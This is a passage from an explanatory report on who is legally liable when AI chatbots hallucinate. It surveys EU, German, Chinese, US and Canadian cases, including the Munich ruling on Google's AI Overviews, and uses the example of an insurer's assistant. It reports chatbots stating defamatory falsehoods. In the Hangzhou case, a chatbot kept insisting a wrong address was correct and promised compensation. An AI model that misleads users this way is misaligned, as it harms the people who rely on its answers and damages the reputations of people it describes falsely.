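Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine owners of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The postponement of the high-risk rules matters for hallucination because they are the part of the Act that directly requires systems to be accurate. Those rules wouldn't have covered the insurer's assistant in any case.

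### Why systemic-risk rules barely reach hallucination

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Hacker and colleagues find that two kinds of hallucination fit the DSA's list of risks: false information about elections, and false statements about individuals, which affect their fundamental rights.

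Under the DSA, even false answers about elections or someone's reputation count only if a very large platform or search engine has built the model into its service. That includes Google's AI Overviews but not a model that an insurer rents for its own website. The insurer's false answer about a missed connection also concerns neither an election nor anyone's reputation. The DSA's list of rights includes consumer protection, so a regulator might take an interest if thousands of apps in one chatbot misdescribed contracts, but probably not if a single insurer's assistant did.

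The AI Act's own definition of systemic risk fits hallucination even less well, because the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older models generally hallucinate more than newer ones. Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" around this problem, which is to argue that errors from advanced models do more harm because they sound more convincing and cite respectable sources. Oumi's test gives this argument some support, since Google's newer model made fewer errors but its citations were less reliable.

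The code of practice lists hallucination among the tendencies owners should consider when they look for risks, but not among its four named risks. The definition also has the perverse effect that hallucination looks less like a problem of advanced models as models improve, even if the total number of false answers rises because more people use them.

Under a recital of the AI Act, an owner that builds a model into a very large platform and manages its risks under the DSA can normally assume it has met the Act's matching duties. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if the DSA assessment covers the model and the platform together. A model whose error rate looks tolerable in a laboratory may still mislead millions of people when a search engine puts its answers above the results.

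### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It tied the publisher to subscription traps run by unrelated companies and told readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about another company, didn't mention the publisher.

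The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information. The publishers went to court, and Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in their favour on May 28 in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I (2026)).

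Google's main defence was that it runs a search engine, which only displays what others have written. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that under German law, someone who makes a harmful statement is directly responsible for it, while a search engine that links to the statement is only indirectly responsible and has to act only once somebody reports an obvious violation. Google also argued that the publishers' complaints hadn't shown an obvious violation, that unhappy customers had posted similar criticisms online, that sensible users know they should check AI answers, and that the text had since changed.

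The court held Google directly responsible for three reasons. First, the overview used its own words and structure. It answered the question with a "yes", sorted the accusations under headings and added advice, none of which came from the linked pages in that form. Second, and most important to the court, it contained claims found in none of the sources, such as the link to the subscription traps. Third, treating overviews like search results would leave victims without a remedy. They couldn't sue whoever wrote the linked pages, because those pages had never made the false claim, and Google would only have to act on obvious violations.

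Google also relied on earlier rulings that spare search engines from checking the pages they list, on the grounds that nobody could use the internet without search. The judges replied that people can manage without overviews, since the links are still there. They added that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, which is essentially the check that Oumi ran.

The court rejected the argument about sensible users for a reason that applies to most chatbots. German press law already protects people against false front-page headlines, even if the article inside is accurate, because many people read only the headline. An overview is also complete in itself, and this one included no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

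The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The judges left open whether an owner must check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained twice. They ordered no damages, but issued an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the listed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law doesn't require proof of fault for an injunction. Two of the publishers' legal claims failed, and Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. PPC Land notes that the order applies beyond Germany. The original text had disappeared, but that didn't help Google because its model could produce the same statements again.

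In June, Google said it would appeal the German ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that accept companies' responsibility for AI output under various laws. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so a related question may reach that court before Google's case does.

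German courts have described Google's role differently. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's complaint about AI summaries that compared its scents with cheap imitations. According to Beckmann (2026), in *LG Berlin II*, the court held that Google had not used the trade marks itself and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. Both decisions can stand because trade mark law and the law on reputation address different questions, but it is hard to reconcile treating Google as the author of one overview with treating it as only the technical provider of another.

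### Two Chinese cases and a default rule

In June 2025, a student asked a Chinese chatbot about a university campus and got a wrong address. When the student objected, the chatbot's replies still presented the answer as correct. They included a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The student sued there and lost in January 2026.

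According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court made three findings. An AI system isn't a legal person, so its promise didn't bind the company. A chatbot is a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company was not at fault, because it had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. Sixth Tone reports that the student had also suffered no real harm, since the false address had not affected any later decision. The judges thought strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, could hold back innovation. Neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

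Cai's analysis, published in October 2026 by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers a second Chinese case. It is probably Li Xiaoliang v. Baidu, described in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (2026). In September 2024, Li, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu's AI search showed a false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, alongside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. He sent Baidu a legal letter and complained through two hotlines, but the claim never fully disappeared.

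Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of a new technology and that it was a neutral provider of technical services. The courts rejected both arguments and found Baidu at fault. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) calls the appeal ruling one of the clearest signs that Chinese courts will hold AI companies to account without imposing strict liability. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost income, damages for distress and an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months. He got a written apology but no money, because the technology was new and Baidu had taken some corrective steps.

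The two results are consistent if the standard of care depends on the subject. A company can treat "sentenced to prison" next to a living person's name as a warning sign and require a reliable source, but it can't check every address in advance. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted in Legal Daily, makes a similar argument about foreseeable high-risk information.

On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court made fault the general basis for liability when AI causes harm, unless existing law provides otherwise. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what precautions the company took, and whether it could foresee and control the risk. If a company receives proper notice that output violates someone's personal rights and doesn't act promptly, it may have to pay for the resulting harm.

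### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun laws. ChatGPT falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The judge ruled for OpenAI for several independent reasons. ChatGPT's replies to Riehl included a warning that it couldn't open his link, and OpenAI's terms included a warning that answers could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl had established that it was false, and he never published it. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone the greater fault that American law requires public figures to prove. Walters also admitted that the statement had caused him no loss.

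| Case | Warnings | Precautions | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers v. Google | The possibility of checking links was no defence | Irrelevant to an injunction | Damage to business reputation | Injunction, no damages |
| Student v. chatbot company (Hangzhou) | Helped the company | Helped the company | None shown | Dismissed |
| Li v. Baidu (Nanjing) | Not a reason in the reported ruling | Baidu could have done more | Damage to reputation | Written apology, no damages |
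| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | Helped OpenAI | Helped OpenAI | None; the only reader wasn't misled | Dismissed |

Much of the difference comes from the remedies sought. The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop, which a court can order without deciding whether Google was careless. Walters and the student wanted money, so they had to prove both fault and loss. The readers also differed, since Riehl knew the source material and was suspicious, while anyone considering a subscription could have seen Google's overview and gone elsewhere.

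A warning may therefore protect an owner in some settings but not others. It works best if the reader sees it next to the answer and can easily check that answer. A traveller at an airport has neither the time nor the training to check an answer against a 30-page policy, so a line saying that "AI can make mistakes" shouldn't give the owner much protection when the assistant exists to explain that policy.

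### The open question under Section 230

An American court may first have to decide whether anyone can sue the owner. Under Section 230, part of a 1996 law, an online service isn't treated as the publisher of information provided by somebody else, so people who object to a Facebook post usually have to sue its author. The protection doesn't apply if the service is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

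An owner can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, much as a search engine picks out a sentence from a web page, and that the user prompted the answer. The opposing argument, which resembles the Munich court's, is that a model that composes a new sentence has created something, particularly if the sentence makes a claim found in no source. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect such output. His remark wasn't a ruling, and the judge in the Walters case didn't have to decide the question because OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230.

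The source of false information may vary from sentence to sentence. If the insurer's draft wrongly says that the policy covers a missed connection and the chatbot repeats it word for word, the false information came from the insurer. If the draft was right but the chatbot's model left out "unless you booked separately", the platform owner's model created the falsehood. A court that made this distinction would need to see both the insurer's draft and the chatbot's reply.

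### When the firm that uses a chatbot has to pay

The best-known case against a firm that deployed a chatbot involved Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, published on another page of the site, didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt's application for the reduction.

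In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, including what its chatbot said, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

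This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't examine how the chatbot worked or who had supplied it. The result was still sensible, because Moffatt had no practical way to investigate the supplier, while Air Canada had chosen the chatbot and knew its own fare rules. Air Canada could also try to recover the money from the supplier if their contract allowed it.

In the Hangzhou case, the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, but the promise had nothing to do with any service the company sold. An insurer that uses an assistant to explain its policies is much more like Air Canada, which put a chatbot on its site to explain its own terms to customers.

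### Whether a chatbot is a product

In most US states, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by certain defects in its products. Garcia v. Character Technologies raised the question of whether this rule covers chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She alleged, among other things, that the app's design was dangerous for children.

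In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech that the US constitution protects. Google remained in the case, partly because it had allegedly supplied a component.

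The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury or appeal court considered the question. The judge's distinction between design and content helps plaintiffs who can point to a missing safeguard. It helps much less with an ordinary hallucination, because a false sentence about an insurance policy looks more like content than design. A plaintiff could try to call it a design defect, for example by arguing that the owner failed to have the reply checked against the insurer's draft.

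EU countries must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products that go on sale after that date. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim, without proving fault, from its manufacturer or from the maker of a defective component, which could be the base model. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

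The directive covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. If the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy excludes hospital treatment and her illness gets worse because she delays, she may have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so she couldn't use it to recover €400 that the assistant's mistake made her spend on a flight.

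Even an injured customer may face a further obstacle, because the directive says that information isn't a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. National courts will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's harmful answer as a defect in software, which counts as a product, or as information, which doesn't.

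US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. Firms that deploy a system would also be liable if they substantially modified or dangerously misused it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the model.

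### The case for strict liability

An owner pays under a fault-based rule only if a court identifies a reasonable precaution the owner failed to take, while under strict liability it pays for the harm whatever it did. Suppose a model's false answers about insurance cost customers €200,000 a year. Checking each reply against the insurer's draft would cost €50,000 a year and prevent €160,000 of the losses. Either rule gives the owner a reason to install the check, provided a court knows the check exists.

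Now suppose the owner's engineers know of a second measure that costs €10,000 and would prevent half of the remaining €40,000 in losses. No outsider has heard of it, so no court will blame the owner for leaving it out. The owner therefore saves nothing by adopting it under a fault-based rule, but under strict liability it spends €10,000 to avoid paying €20,000. This is the best argument for strict liability in AI, because owners know far more about their models than any judge can learn in a trial. Strict liability also gives owners a reason to stop showing answers that cause more harm than they earn.

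The argument fails if few people claim, and most people won't hire a lawyer over €400. If only one loss in ten leads to a claim, the first check costs the owner €50,000 and saves it €16,000 in compensation, so the owner has no financial reason to install it even under strict liability. Strict liability therefore needs cheap procedures, such as the tribunal that heard Moffatt's case, or collective lawsuits that combine thousands of small losses.

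### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability could discourage companies and researchers from publishing open models, because they would have to pay for injuries involving copies they can't monitor or repair and often earn nothing from. If many stopped publishing, developers would depend more on a few hosted services. The EU directive reduces this problem by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product. It seems right for that company to bear the liability, though cases in which a large company gives away a model to promote its paid services remain difficult.

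AI losses are also difficult to insure because many may occur at once. Suppose 1,000 apps each have a 1% chance of causing a €1 million loss this year. The expected total loss is €10 million in either of the following cases.

| | Standard deviation of the total loss | Worst plausible year |
|---|---|---|
| Each app fails independently | About €3 million | About €20 million |
| All the apps fail together because they share a base model | About €100 million | €1 billion |

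An insurer can cover the first group by collecting slightly more than €10 million in premiums. To cover the second, it would need a reserve of nearly €1 billion for a loss that occurs once in a century. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Lawmakers could cap an owner's total liability for one fault, as many countries do for nuclear accidents, but victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining losses.

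Strict liability might also push model owners into their customers' businesses. An owner that had to pay for every false answer about travel insurance would bear part of the insurer's risk without collecting the premiums or controlling the policy documents. It could raise its prices, refuse small customers or sell travel insurance itself. Selling insurance would let it write clearer policies and fix errors at their source, but would replace many independent firms with one. An owner is less likely to enter the business if the law lets it recover money from a developer whose own mistake caused the loss. Contracts can also give it that right, though a small insurer may have to accept whatever terms the owner offers.

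These objections are strongest for financial losses that depend on how a developer uses a model, and weakest for errors that only the owner can prevent and for physical injuries, where the harm is serious and companies already know how to insure products.

### One false answer, and who could face a lawsuit

Suppose the customer in Madrid asks whether her policy covers a missed connection. The insurer's server returns a correct draft, "Yes, unless you booked separately", but the chatbot's model shortens it to "Yes". The customer, who had booked separately, expects a refund and buys a €400 flight instead of a €60 night bus ticket. The insurer rejects her claim.

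The amount she can recover depends on the legal theory. If a court treats the answer as a promise by the insurer, she gets €400. If it treats the answer as careless misinformation, she gets what she lost by not knowing the truth. Had she known, she would have paid €60 for the bus, so her loss is €340.

| Where | Claim against the insurer | Claim against the platform owner |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The better claim, based on her contract and the insurer's duty to advise her properly | Difficult; the Munich ruling protected reputations, and product liability excludes purely financial loss |
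| British Columbia | Strong if the assistant is on the insurer's own website, as in Moffatt | Uncertain; Moffatt didn't sue the supplier |
| United States | Misrepresentation or state consumer law | Difficult; she has a real loss, but has to overcome warnings, limits on suing for financial loss and perhaps Section 230 |
| China | Possible if the insurer was at fault | Possible if the owner was at fault; she can prove a loss, but warnings and precautions count against her |

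The insurer has a better defence for an error in the owner's chatbot than for one on its own website. In Moffatt, Air Canada was responsible for everything on its own site, but here the insurer wrote a correct draft and the owner's model changed it before showing it to the customer. The customer would reply that the insurer chose to serve her through the chatbot and put its name on the answer. No leading case has settled this. A court that followed the reasoning in Moffatt might still make the insurer pay first, because the customer has a contract with it and can't tell which model dropped the condition.

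The insurer could then try to recover the €340 from the owner, whose model caused the loss. Its chances would depend on the contract, and such contracts often disclaim accuracy and cap the owner's liability. It would also need the final wording of the reply, which only the customer and the owner have. Before listing the assistant, the insurer should ask for the right to see the final reply whenever a customer complains, and for the owner's agreement to pay for errors its model adds to a correct draft.
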